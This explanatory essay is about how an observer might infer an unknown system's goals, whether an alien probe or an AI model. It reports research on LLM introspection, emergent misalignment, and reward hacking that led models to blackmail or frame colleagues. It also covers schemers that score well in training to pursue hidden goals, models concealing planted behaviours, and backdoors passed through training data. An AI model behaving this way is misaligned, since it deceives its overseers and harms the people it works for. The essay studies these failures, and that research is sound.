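An investigator who can't infer a system's goals from its behaviour or internals could ask the system what they are. The investigator would then have to work out what the reply means and decide whether to believe it. People who share a language hardly notice that they are interpreting each other. With a probe, interpretation would be the main difficulty, and some philosophers think the difficulty remains even when a language model replies in fluent English.

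### A rabbit, or parts of one

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses this means "Lo, a rabbit". She tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?". The speaker agrees when she points at a rabbit and disagrees when she points at an owl.

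A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". This guess passes every test the first one does, because wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. The translator could point at the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask this she must already have translated "is the same as", and the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes fits both guesses. Philosophers still disagree about whether a better question could decide between the guesses, or whether a translator can always make a strange guess fit by changing the translations of other words.

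Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because rival translations would remain even if we had settled every physical fact. He agreed that people translate successfully in practice, and that "rabbit" is the sensible choice because it makes conversation easier. Someone who only wants to know whether there are rabbits nearby can leave the question open, much as an observer can ignore the units of a reward function.

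### What charity assumes

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, pointed out a more troublesome ambiguity. Suppose a speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains. We could work out what the words mean if we knew she believed it was raining, or work out what she believed if we knew what the words meant, but we start out knowing neither. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as rational and, in simple cases, mostly right about her surroundings.

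Charity doesn't always produce a single interpretation. Davidson considers someone who calls emeralds "blue". We can take her to mean green and be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong about them. He held that either reading will do if we apply it consistently. But only the first reading makes her a reliable witness, so deciding what a speaker means can already involve deciding how far to believe her.

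In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked how all the physical facts about a person called Karl could determine what he believes, wants and means. He proposed six constraints on any answer.

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have, given his evidence and training |
| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
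| Truthfulness | He tries to say "lion" only when there is a lion, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or ours |

These constraints rule out the creature that wants B and plans as badly as possible, because its desires give it no good reason to pick A. But they rule it out by definition, not because of anything it did. If someone proved that two quite different interpretations could satisfy all six constraints perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

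On Davidson's view, charity is an assumption that the interpreter brings, not evidence about the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that for him we can revise any particular belief we attribute, but not the principle, because all interpretation presupposes it. Lewis adds that our ordinary theory of persons both defines what counts as having beliefs, desires and meanings and makes the empirical claim that nearly all humans have them. Long experience supports that claim, so evidence supports charity towards a human stranger, but nobody has comparable experience with probes.

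An interpretation that predicts new utterances provides some evidence. If the probe sends a certain pulse before every solar flare, the pulse is a good sign of a flare whatever the probe believes, if it believes anything. But this is evidence only of a link between the signal and the world, and we still need charity to infer a belief from it.

It also helps to have seen other systems of the same kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective calculator, the same state may do something else, but Lewis thinks it still counts as storing that number because of what it does in the other calculators. If there is only one probe, we can't compare it with others to tell its defects from its normal workings.

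### Words with no counterpart

Lewis's triangle principle assumes that our language can express whatever Karl believes. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that this may be false of an AI. Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system sifts medical records, weather data and traffic records, and picks out several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of one crucial factor. This factor could be an undiscovered disease, or it could fit no category that people have. In the second case translation would fail, because it matches sentences that have the same content and we would have no sentence with that content. An AI that redesigned its own maps might produce something even stranger, with nothing like a subject and predicate.

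Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. Speaking requires finely detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could attribute these to a speaker whose words we couldn't translate. An intermediary wouldn't help either. If a visitor from Saturn told us he was translating from Plutonian, which we couldn't translate ourselves, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

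This is a good argument against ever being confident that we have met such a language. It is a weaker argument that an AI's outputs can't carry information we have no words for, since outputs can be useful or dangerous without counting as speech. Cappelen and Dever also point out that a system may have no beliefs or desires, in which case the principle of charity doesn't apply. And we might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently even if none of our own categories sorted them the same way.

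They suggest two ways to cope. *Bridging* looks for something in our language that does a similar job. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so on some theories they differ in content, but a listener who treats one as the other will still understand the speaker well enough. *Integration* means learning the alien category ourselves, well enough to use it without the AI. If we only defined "gloobish" as whatever makes the AI's red light flash, we would learn nothing new about what the light responds to.

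Predicting the light on new cases would be a reasonable test of whether people had done so, but like any finite test, it could fail to rule out rival categories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example in which "green" applies to green things until some future date and to blue things afterwards. Lewis later argued that the right interpretation favours natural properties, such as being green, over contrived ones like this. That may work for this example, but a category that covers patients, birds and air pressure already looks contrived to us, and it might still be the right one.

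The problem can also arise with familiar words and numbers. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank whose AI gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550. The bank tells her it represents her creditworthiness. But the programmers trained the network to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases, so 550 could equally mean "an assessor would have given her 550". The two readings differ wherever assessors tend to be wrong, which is where the bank most needs to know what the number means.

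### Messages from strangers

Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations have a more hopeful argument. Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, argues that we need to understand only those aliens enough like us to build radio or laser transmitters. He is answering an objection that draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Physicists before and after Einstein used the word "mass" so differently that Kuhn thought their theories had no common measure, and an alien science might differ from ours far more. Lemarchand also cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who expected any intelligent problem-solver to face limits of space, time and resources, and therefore to discover arithmetic and reasoning about causes.

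The mathematician Hans Freudenthal tried to build on such common ground in Lincos, a language he designed in 1960 for messages into space. Its lessons start with pulses that stand for numbers and teach the signs for addition and equality through repeated examples. Later lessons present short scenes in which characters question one another and judge the answers. A receiver who can count could probably follow the arithmetic. To follow the scenes, the receiver must also recognise a conversation, and it is much less certain that engineers everywhere share that ability.

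The argument resembles Yudkowsky's about gears, since arithmetic is useful for almost any goal. We can therefore infer little from arithmetic about which goal the senders have. The argument also works best if they want us to understand. Lemarchand builds on an "anti-cryptography" principle, by which senders should leave the receiver with as few unknowns as possible, and a probe's makers may not have wanted to follow it.

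A receiver may be able to recover some features of a message without knowing anything about how the sender encoded it. In 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo telescope transmitted a picture as a string of 1,679 binary digits. That number is 23 times 73, and both factors are prime, so apart from a single line, the digits fill a rectangle only as 23 columns and 73 rows or as 73 columns and 23 rows. *Optimal Spatial Deconvolution and Message Reconstruction from a Large Generative Model* (Zenil, Adams and Abrahão, 2023) describes a method that doesn't depend on the receiver noticing the primes. It arranges the digits in many different ways and estimates the complexity of each result, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The estimated complexity dropped sharply at 23 columns, because a wrong width shifts each row against the next and makes the picture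 look random.

The method still worked when noise randomised 3 per cent of the digits, but could not detect the signal when there was more noise than that. It also needs the message to contain patterns. A sender who compressed a message as far as possible would remove them, and the result would look random to anyone without the key.

Even a receiver that reconstructs a picture perfectly learns only its layout. The Arecibo picture shows a human, a telescope and a strand of DNA, but Zenil and colleagues say these images depend almost completely on human visual conventions. A receiver that had never seen a drawing could arrange every dot correctly without realising that the dots depict anything.

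### When a report is evidence

Once we understand a reply, we can ask whether it is true. A thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature because the reading would have been different if the temperature had been. To be evidence, a system's report about itself needs a similar link to the state it describes. We can measure the strength of the evidence by dividing the probability of the report if the state is present by its probability if the state is absent, and a ratio of 1 means the report is not evidence either way.

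Even a good link isn't enough if the system has a reason to mislead us. Lewis thought we could read Karl's beliefs from what Karl is disposed to say, unless Karl had some special reason for deception or secrecy. But whether Karl has such a reason depends on what he wants, which may be what we are trying to find out. Lewis preferred to start with everything Karl does, including his speech, and to interpret his words afterwards. A denial can be very weak evidence, as it was with Sheshadri's models, which had learned not to confess to their planted behaviours.

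Researchers can study the link on its own by changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's models. For example, to get a pattern representing dust, he recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern while it processed the next question, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly.

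Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, gave these results.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best strength and place in the network | Success in about 20% of trials |
| Nothing injected | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random pattern injected, at greater strength | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept injected, and the model told to discuss any concept it likes if it notices nothing | Success in 18% of 50 trials |
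| Concept injected, but the model asked only whether it is experiencing anything unusual | Two suggestive answers in 50 trials |

The fourth row tests whether the model claims to notice a thought just as an excuse to talk about it. When given another excuse, the model did about equally well. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

A yes from this model is therefore much more informative than a no. Suppose researchers inject a thought in half of all trials. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 per cent, but a yes would still raise the probability of an injection from 50 to at least 87 per cent. A no would lower it only to about 45 per cent. If injections occurred in one trial in a hundred, more than nine in ten yeses could be false alarms, so even a model with an impressive experimental record may not be reliable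 enough to detect something rare.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he also added a pattern for bread to its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text, but it was wrong about who had chosen the word.

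### What the reports track

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that Lindsey's conclusion is too strong. It claims that the models' reports depend on whether something is unusual, not specifically on whether someone has altered their activations, so the reports do not show that a model monitors its own states. The paper also criticises experiments in which models learn to classify their own activations. The correct labels could often be predicted from the input text alone, and when the researchers broke that connection, performance fell almost to chance.

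The criticism of the classification experiments seems decisive where it applies. The objection to Lindsey is partly about what a model must do to count as introspecting, since he allows that it may recognise only that a thought is out of place. A signal that something is odd could still be useful to an investigator, though it would reveal much less than a description of the model's goals.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether the visible text could explain a model's reports of injected patterns. It keeps the text the same while varying whether and where researchers inject a pattern into the model. Intervening on two internal components, a "gate" and a "router", affected whether the model reported an injection and which position it named. This is good evidence that the reports have an internal cause, but injected states are artificial, and models might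 report less accurately on states that arise naturally.

Experiments closer to ordinary use have given mixed results. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied models' numerical ratings of their own states. Steering a model along directions associated with emotions moved its ratings as expected, so the ratings depended on something internal. But asking for a rating disturbed the state being rated, much as pressing a key on one of Moore's machines could destroy information about its starting state. The paper advises against using such ratings unless someone has shown that they track the state as it was before the question.

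A stricter test is whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence could. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Similar models give similar answers, so a model can describe itself accurately without introspection.

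The same overview describes experiments in which researchers planted hints to the answers in models' prompts. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. In classic experiments, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. A background document in *Latent Introspection* (2026) notes that psychologists generally separate reports of what someone is experiencing from explanations of why. Naming an injected concept is a report, while Claude's claim to have carried the 1 was an explanation. Asking "Why did you do that?" may therefore be less reliable than asking "What are you representing now?", although investigators often care more about the answer to the first question.

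### Fluency learned from people

Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, feelings and motives. Lindsey observes that models can learn from this to act as if they introspect, whether or not they do. If a model would say "I want to be helpful" whether or not it introspects, the sentence is hardly evidence of what it wants. The sentence might still be true, just as a model can correctly call itself a language model because training taught it those words, without consulting anything about its own structure.

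Later training also affects what models say about themselves. Models trained only to predict text often claimed to notice injected thoughts when there were none, and none identified real injections more often than it raised false alarms. The finished models raised almost no false alarms, but some versions trained mainly to avoid refusing requests raised many. A model's report that it detects nothing may therefore reflect its training as much as a vivid description does.

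Injection experiments avoid much of this problem because a model could not have learned from human writing that the researcher had picked "dust" from a list of 50 words. The experiments don't verify the model's remarks about how the thought felt, which Lindsey warns it may have invented. To check a report about goals in the same way, an investigator would need to know or control the goal beforehand.

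If a probe sent a message describing familiar wants and fears, that would be more striking than the same description from a language model, because the probe couldn't have copied it from human writing. But we would have to translate the message first, and an interpreter who relies on the principle of charity will tend to find familiar wants and fears in it whether or not they are there.

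## What does a system's origin tell you about its goals?

An observer who sees a creature always pick A and concludes that it doesn't really want B is relying on a prior, as is an interpreter who reads a stranger charitably. That prior can't come from the behaviour of the creature or the stranger, but it can sometimes come from knowing how they came to exist. Evolution, for example, all but rules out an animal that wants to starve but keeps eating because it always picks the worst action for its goal.

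For Hubinger's maze agent, a record of the training mazes would show whether every door was red. If some were blue, an agent that wanted only red things would have lost points there, and training would probably have changed it. The company can also train more agents in the same way, whereas astronomers cannot obtain more probes to compare. If fifteen out of twenty agents turn out to prefer red objects, the company should give the next one roughly a three-in-four chance of doing so, even before observing its behaviour.

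### What evolution selected and what it produced

Human evolution is the standard example of a process that selected for one thing and produced creatures that want other things. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. Simple animals evolved fixed responses to particular signals. More complicated animals evolved drives such as hunger and lust, and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. The sex drive used to lead to children reliably enough, but contraception lets people satisfy it without reproducing. Learning why they have the drive doesn't make them want to spread their genes instead. Even people who want children rarely want to spread their genes as widely as possible, for example by donating to hundreds of sperm banks.

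The essay also suggests why selection favoured the proxy. An early ape could feel desire but had no concept of a gene, so selection could not have given it the goal of making its genes more common. More generally, a process that selects for results tends to keep the first motive that produces them, and that motive may stop producing them when conditions change.

*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* objects that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all the pale ones breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In the essay's worked example, each copy of the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, compared with 32.5 for each copy of the gene for darkness. Those numbers are the genes' fitness,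 but the breeder is selecting for paleness. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who wanted sex, wanted children and looked after them, and most people still do. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, and foragers had fewer children than farmers, for whom children were more useful. On this view, humans still pursue what selection favoured, and a developer who always rewards the same thing should get a system that sticks to it even more closely.

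The objection is right that nobody should have expected evolution to produce creatures that care about fitness as such, and this makes the human case look much less like a collapse. But an observer who knows only that a process favoured high fitness, or high scores, still does not know which motives produced them. Keeping the scoring rule fixed does not settle this, because the motives depend on the situations in which the system earned its scores. The human case is also a sample of one, since only one species has invented contraception. Experiments on trained systems are better evidence because researchers can repeat them.

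### Goals that earn the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, describes a model that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Training strengthens whatever in the network produced highly rewarded actions. Several quite different motives would produce the same actions, and so receive the same reward.

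| What the model wants | Why it scores well in training | What it may do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | It aims at the score directly | Follow whatever rewards are on offer |
| Something in the distant future, such as paperclips | A low score would lead training to change it, or the company to discard it | Seek power, which would help it make paperclips |
| Many narrow things, such as passing tests when it writes code | Each motive pays off in the tasks where it applies | Anything from ordinary work to a bid for power, depending on the mix |

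If two motives lead to the same actions, training can't favour one over the other. It may even work against the motive the developer intended. For example, if one of the coding tests is wrong, a model that tries to write good code will fail it and score lower than one that tries to pass the tests.

The essay compares this to Bayesian inference, with selection supplying the evidence and priors deciding between motives that fit it equally well. It gives conflicting reasons for expecting particular motives. For example, training that favours quick computation may favour a patchwork of narrow drives, which needs less reasoning about the future, but such a patchwork would cope badly with unfamiliar tasks. The essay also argues that training probably does not push hard enough to make models score as well as they could. Many never try the cheats that would have raised their scores, so they stay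 closer to what they learned from human text. A later post by the same author, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out a much-disputed counting argument about schemers, which are systems that score well in training as a means to some other goal. The argument is that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to scheme, whereas only fairly specific goals lead it to score well without scheming. Since more goals lead to scheming, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

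*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function can fit those 992 examples perfectly whatever answers it gives to the rest, so nearly all the functions that fit them fail on new sums, yet trained networks do generalise. Such bad solutions are also easy to find deliberately. Researchers who rewarded an image classifier for doing badly on new examples got networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other images. Ordinary training avoids these solutions because learning methods strongly favour some solutions over others.

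This convincingly answers the counting argument, since the number of ways to be something is a poor guide to how often a particular process will produce it. The new sums came from the same source as the old ones, so the examples pointed towards a right answer. The result is less reassuring about goals, because a hidden goal can agree with the intended one on every problem of that kind.

The essay replies that goals have no such precise content. It discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most dots are flies, selection can't distinguish the two. The essay holds that there is no further fact about the frog's aim, and that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. That may be true of the frog in its own pond, but whatever we call its aim, someone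 who plans to move it to a pond where black seeds drift past needs to know what it will snap at there.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Early experiments on it show that learning methods can favour an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Training had rewarded only reaching the coin, but going to the end had always earned the same points.

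Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels made this less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that fairly little variation was enough. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. Its training had not required this, so here the learning method's inductive biases helped produce the behaviour the developers wanted.

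Anyone who had examined the training levels and noticed that the coin never moved could have predicted the ambiguity without watching the agent play. They could not have predicted from the levels alone which goal the agent would learn. Noticing such a regularity is easy in a game with a few kinds of object, but the text that trains a language model has far too many regularities for anyone to list.

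### Bad code and bad character

Recent experiments show that training a language model on one narrow task can change much more than the behaviour it rewards. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes but did not warn of them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The more capable GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time after the training. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

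Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Apparently, neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not just their content. They distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers don't seem to serve any goal. In this case, a system's origin predicts something more like a bad character than a particular aim.

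In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary questions can fail to reveal such a change. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for poisoned fish dishes. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful. They also trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when nine tenths of the mixture was insecure code, less than 0.4 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were harmful. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code, 25 per cent were harmful. A model trained on bad examples and then on 10,000 good ones had the same weakness.

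GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-class examples also gave harmful answers when a question mentioned an educational purpose. The earlier comparison did not show this because none of its questions mentioned one.

Knowing a system's origin is most useful to a tester when only specific inputs trigger a fault. Random testing is nearly certain to miss such a fault, but someone who knows that the training data included poisoned fish will think of asking about the sea.

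The evidence is mixed on whether a model that learns to cheat for reward also becomes worse in other ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models on programming tasks with loopholes in the scoring. Most learned to exploit the loopholes, but their behaviour outside those tasks varied greatly between models and tests. One small model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65 per cent of runs of one test, yet gave bad answers to only 2.5 per cent of Betley's questions. A comparison model trained on tasks without loopholes also drifted slightly, so cheating may not explain all of the change in behaviour.

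In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov got two larger models to cheat often and found essentially no wider misconduct, even when they tried to provoke it by telling one of the models during training that cheating was evil. Both models are capable of broad misalignment, since they develop it when trained on written examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models in their experiment learned a set of tricks without coming to see themselves as cheats, but they can't rule out that the training was too weak.

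What a model is told during training can also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that a version of Llama 3.3 that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail people and frame colleagues. When its instructions said throughout training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much but did not become worse in other ways. The researchers then tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but its stated beliefs did not predict how training would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents.

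Knowing that a model was trained on tasks where cheating was rewarded is therefore not enough to predict its character. You also need to know how it learned to cheat, what instructions it was given and what data it had trained on before. No settled theory can make up for missing details, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

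### Goals that almost any goal requires

When nobody knows a system's origin, two general claims about goals may still apply. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that sufficiently capable goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources, unless their designers prevent it. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove any if somebody switches it off, and it can prove more with more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea under the name *instrumental convergence*. He also proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

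The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible for an intelligent system. It rules out the argument that visitors clever enough to cross interstellar space must also be kind, but it doesn't make them likely to be unkind. Concluding from the thesis that a system's goal is probably alien to us would require treating the possible goals as about equally likely, which is the mistake in the counting argument. A company that trains a model on human text has good reason to expect some goals much more than others.

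You can predict more about what a system will do from instrumental convergence, but only if the system plans far enough ahead, can get resources and gains more from them than it gives up to get them. The corridor robot has a use for its dock but would gain nothing from a second corridor. Language models that solve one short task at a time may not meet these conditions either. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes another route, in which a system that repeatedly finds knowledge and power useful in training comes to want them for their own sake.

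Where the conditions do hold, we can use the argument to predict a system's behaviour but not to identify the goal behind it. If benevolent and hostile systems would both gather energy, seeing a system gather energy doesn't change the odds that it is hostile. We would learn more from what it does with the energy, and from what it leaves alone even when that puts it at a disadvantage.

### Guessing at the motives of aliens

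Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, applies instrumental convergence to other civilisations. He accepts that we can know nothing about their ultimate goals, but argues that any civilisation would want to survive and acquire resources. He reasons that a very advanced one could make most things at home, so the resource worth travelling for is information. He concludes that it would send probes to inhabited planets, hide them, study the inhabitants and destroy any who were about to become dangerous.

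Lane's starting point does not depend on human nature, but most of his later steps do. He supports them with examples from a single species: the history of espionage, the extermination of peaceful peoples and an American vice-president's view that even a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear threat calls for a full response. He fairly says that we have no reason to think an alien society's ethics would extend to other planets, but we also have no reason to think they wouldn't. A civilisation whose final goal included the welfare of strangers would have a reason not to kill them.

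Lane notes that if some ancient civilisation had destroyed every possible rival, we would not be here. He takes our survival as a sign that nobody has done this, and perhaps that we are still worth studying. Our survival is weak evidence, because nobody on a destroyed planet would be left to draw the opposite conclusion.

In *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, Caballero (2022) uses humanity's record of invasions to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy are malicious. He counts the invasions that 51 countries began between 1915 and 2022. For each country, he multiplies its share of the invasions by its share of the world's military spending, then adds up the results and divides by 195, the number of countries. The result is 0.026 per cent, or 0.028 at the upper limit. He treats this as the probability that humanity would invade another civilisation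 if it could. Invasions have become about 1.15 per cent rarer each year. At current rates of growth in energy use, humanity would be capable of travel to nearby stars in about 260 years, and by then the probability would have fallen to 0.0014 per cent. He multiplies this by an estimated 15,785 civilisations in the galaxy to get 0.22 malicious ones.

Caballero then divides by 40 billion habitable planets to get the chance that a message to one of them would reach a malicious civilisation. He reports 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ per cent, but his figures give about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent, a hundred times less. He also compares the chance per message with the chance per year that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth, which are different kinds of rate.

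The 0.028 per cent is a much bigger problem than the arithmetic. That figure would halve if the Earth had another 195 small countries with no armies, although nobody would be any less warlike. It also has no unit of time, so it can't be the probability of an invasion in a year or a century. Even with a better formula, the estimate would still extrapolate from one century of one species to the whole galaxy. The 0.22 follows from assuming that every civilisation resembles a calmer version of ours, and is not evidence that they do.

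In 2011, Seth Baum and two colleagues took a more cautious approach in "Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?", sorting possible encounters by their effects on us. Extraterrestrials might help by sharing knowledge, or we might benefit just from learning that they exist. They might be indifferent, or impossible for us to detect. They might harm us out of selfishness, or by accident, for example by carrying a disease. They might even harm us out of concern for others, if they judged us a danger to life elsewhere, so learning that visitors are ethical would not show that we were safe. These scenarios inevitably draw on human experience too, and the list may be incomplete, but relying on human experience matters less when listing possibilities than when estimating a probability.

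In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb considers an alien probe that has already arrived. He argues that we are most likely to meet whatever technology is best at lasting, copying itself and spreading. This selection argument needs no facts about humans, but we can infer more from it about a probe's abilities than about its goals, since one could build a durable, self-copying probe to explore, to conquer or to leave gifts. Loeb also doubts that all intelligent beings would share a morality, but he bases that doubt on human history.

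Loeb proposes that we first study what information the probe seeks, then see how it responds to what we do. He wants governments to coordinate through a body such as the United Nations, because mixed messages would make the probe's responses harder to interpret. This is sensible experimental design. But if Lane is right that nearly any visitor would gather information, watching the probe do so won't tell us whether it is hostile, and a hostile probe could respond kindly for as long as that suited it. Loeb himself mentions the Trojan Horse. He also thinks we might need our own AI to interpret the alien one, which would mean relying on a second optimiser that nobody designed in detail. His closing comparison with a gunfight, where the first to draw may survive, is hard to reconcile with the patient study he recommends.

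### Trusting each link

Even someone who knows exactly where a system came from may be deceived. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". People write programs as source code, which they can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compiler that recognises when it is compiling the Unix login program and adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second trick, which recognises when the compiler is compiling a new version of itself and inserts both tricks into that version. He could then delete them from the source code. Anyone who used this compiler to compile the cleaned compiler source code would get another compromised compiler.

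An auditor could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. The fault is only in the compiler's binary, which an earlier binary produced. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and noted that the same trick would work at lower levels, down to the hardware.

Language models can now also have ancestors, because developers often train them on text that other models wrote. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time, and afterwards it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. When the numbers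 came from a model trained on insecure code, about 10 per cent of the second model's answers to ordinary questions were harmful. Yet the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, so an auditor reading the training data would have seen only harmless numbers.

Reward models are another link between a system's origin and its goals. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that narrow harmful training can reverse a reward model's preferences on subjects the training never covered, with little loss of general ability. To infer a model's goals from its high scores, a developer would also have to know what the reward model had learned to score highly.

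The computer scientist David A. Wheeler demonstrated a partial defence against Thompson's trick. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect. If they match exactly, the suspect contains nothing that is not in its source code, unless both compilers carry the same trick. Unrelated ancestry also helped in experiments by Cloud and colleagues, where a love of owls generally did not pass between models that had started from different parameters. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because they had started from the same parameters, so models with different names are not necessarily independent.

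## Can you use its output without trusting it?

If a stranger gives you directions, you can check them on a map without having to trust the stranger. An observer who can't establish a system's goals may be able to check its output in a similar way, using a *verifier*, a procedure that checks an answer without relying on the honesty of whoever supplied it. A verifier is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and when the answer can do no harm before the check is complete.

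Suppose a radio telescope picks up a message from another civilisation, and the message contains a program with instructions for running it. The senders may be generous, hostile or long dead, and the receivers must decide what to do with the program without knowing which.

### A message that has to run

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, distinguish messages that people can read on paper from messages that need a computer. Astronomers could print a picture of black and white dots, and any harm would then come from its meaning. A message full of equations and large diagrams would need a computer. Their example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, written in the typesetting language TeX. TeX can express any computation, so anyone who typesets the proof is running the sender's program.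 A sender might also compress a long message to save transmission time. The receiver would then have to run the sender's decompression routine, which could take billions of steps.

Hippke and Learned argue that nobody could rely on isolating the computer for ever, because people must interact with the program to gain anything from it. They conclude that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, and that a civilisation unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy it. Even that may be impossible if the signal repeats and amateurs can receive it. Yet they strongly encourage people to read the message, because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

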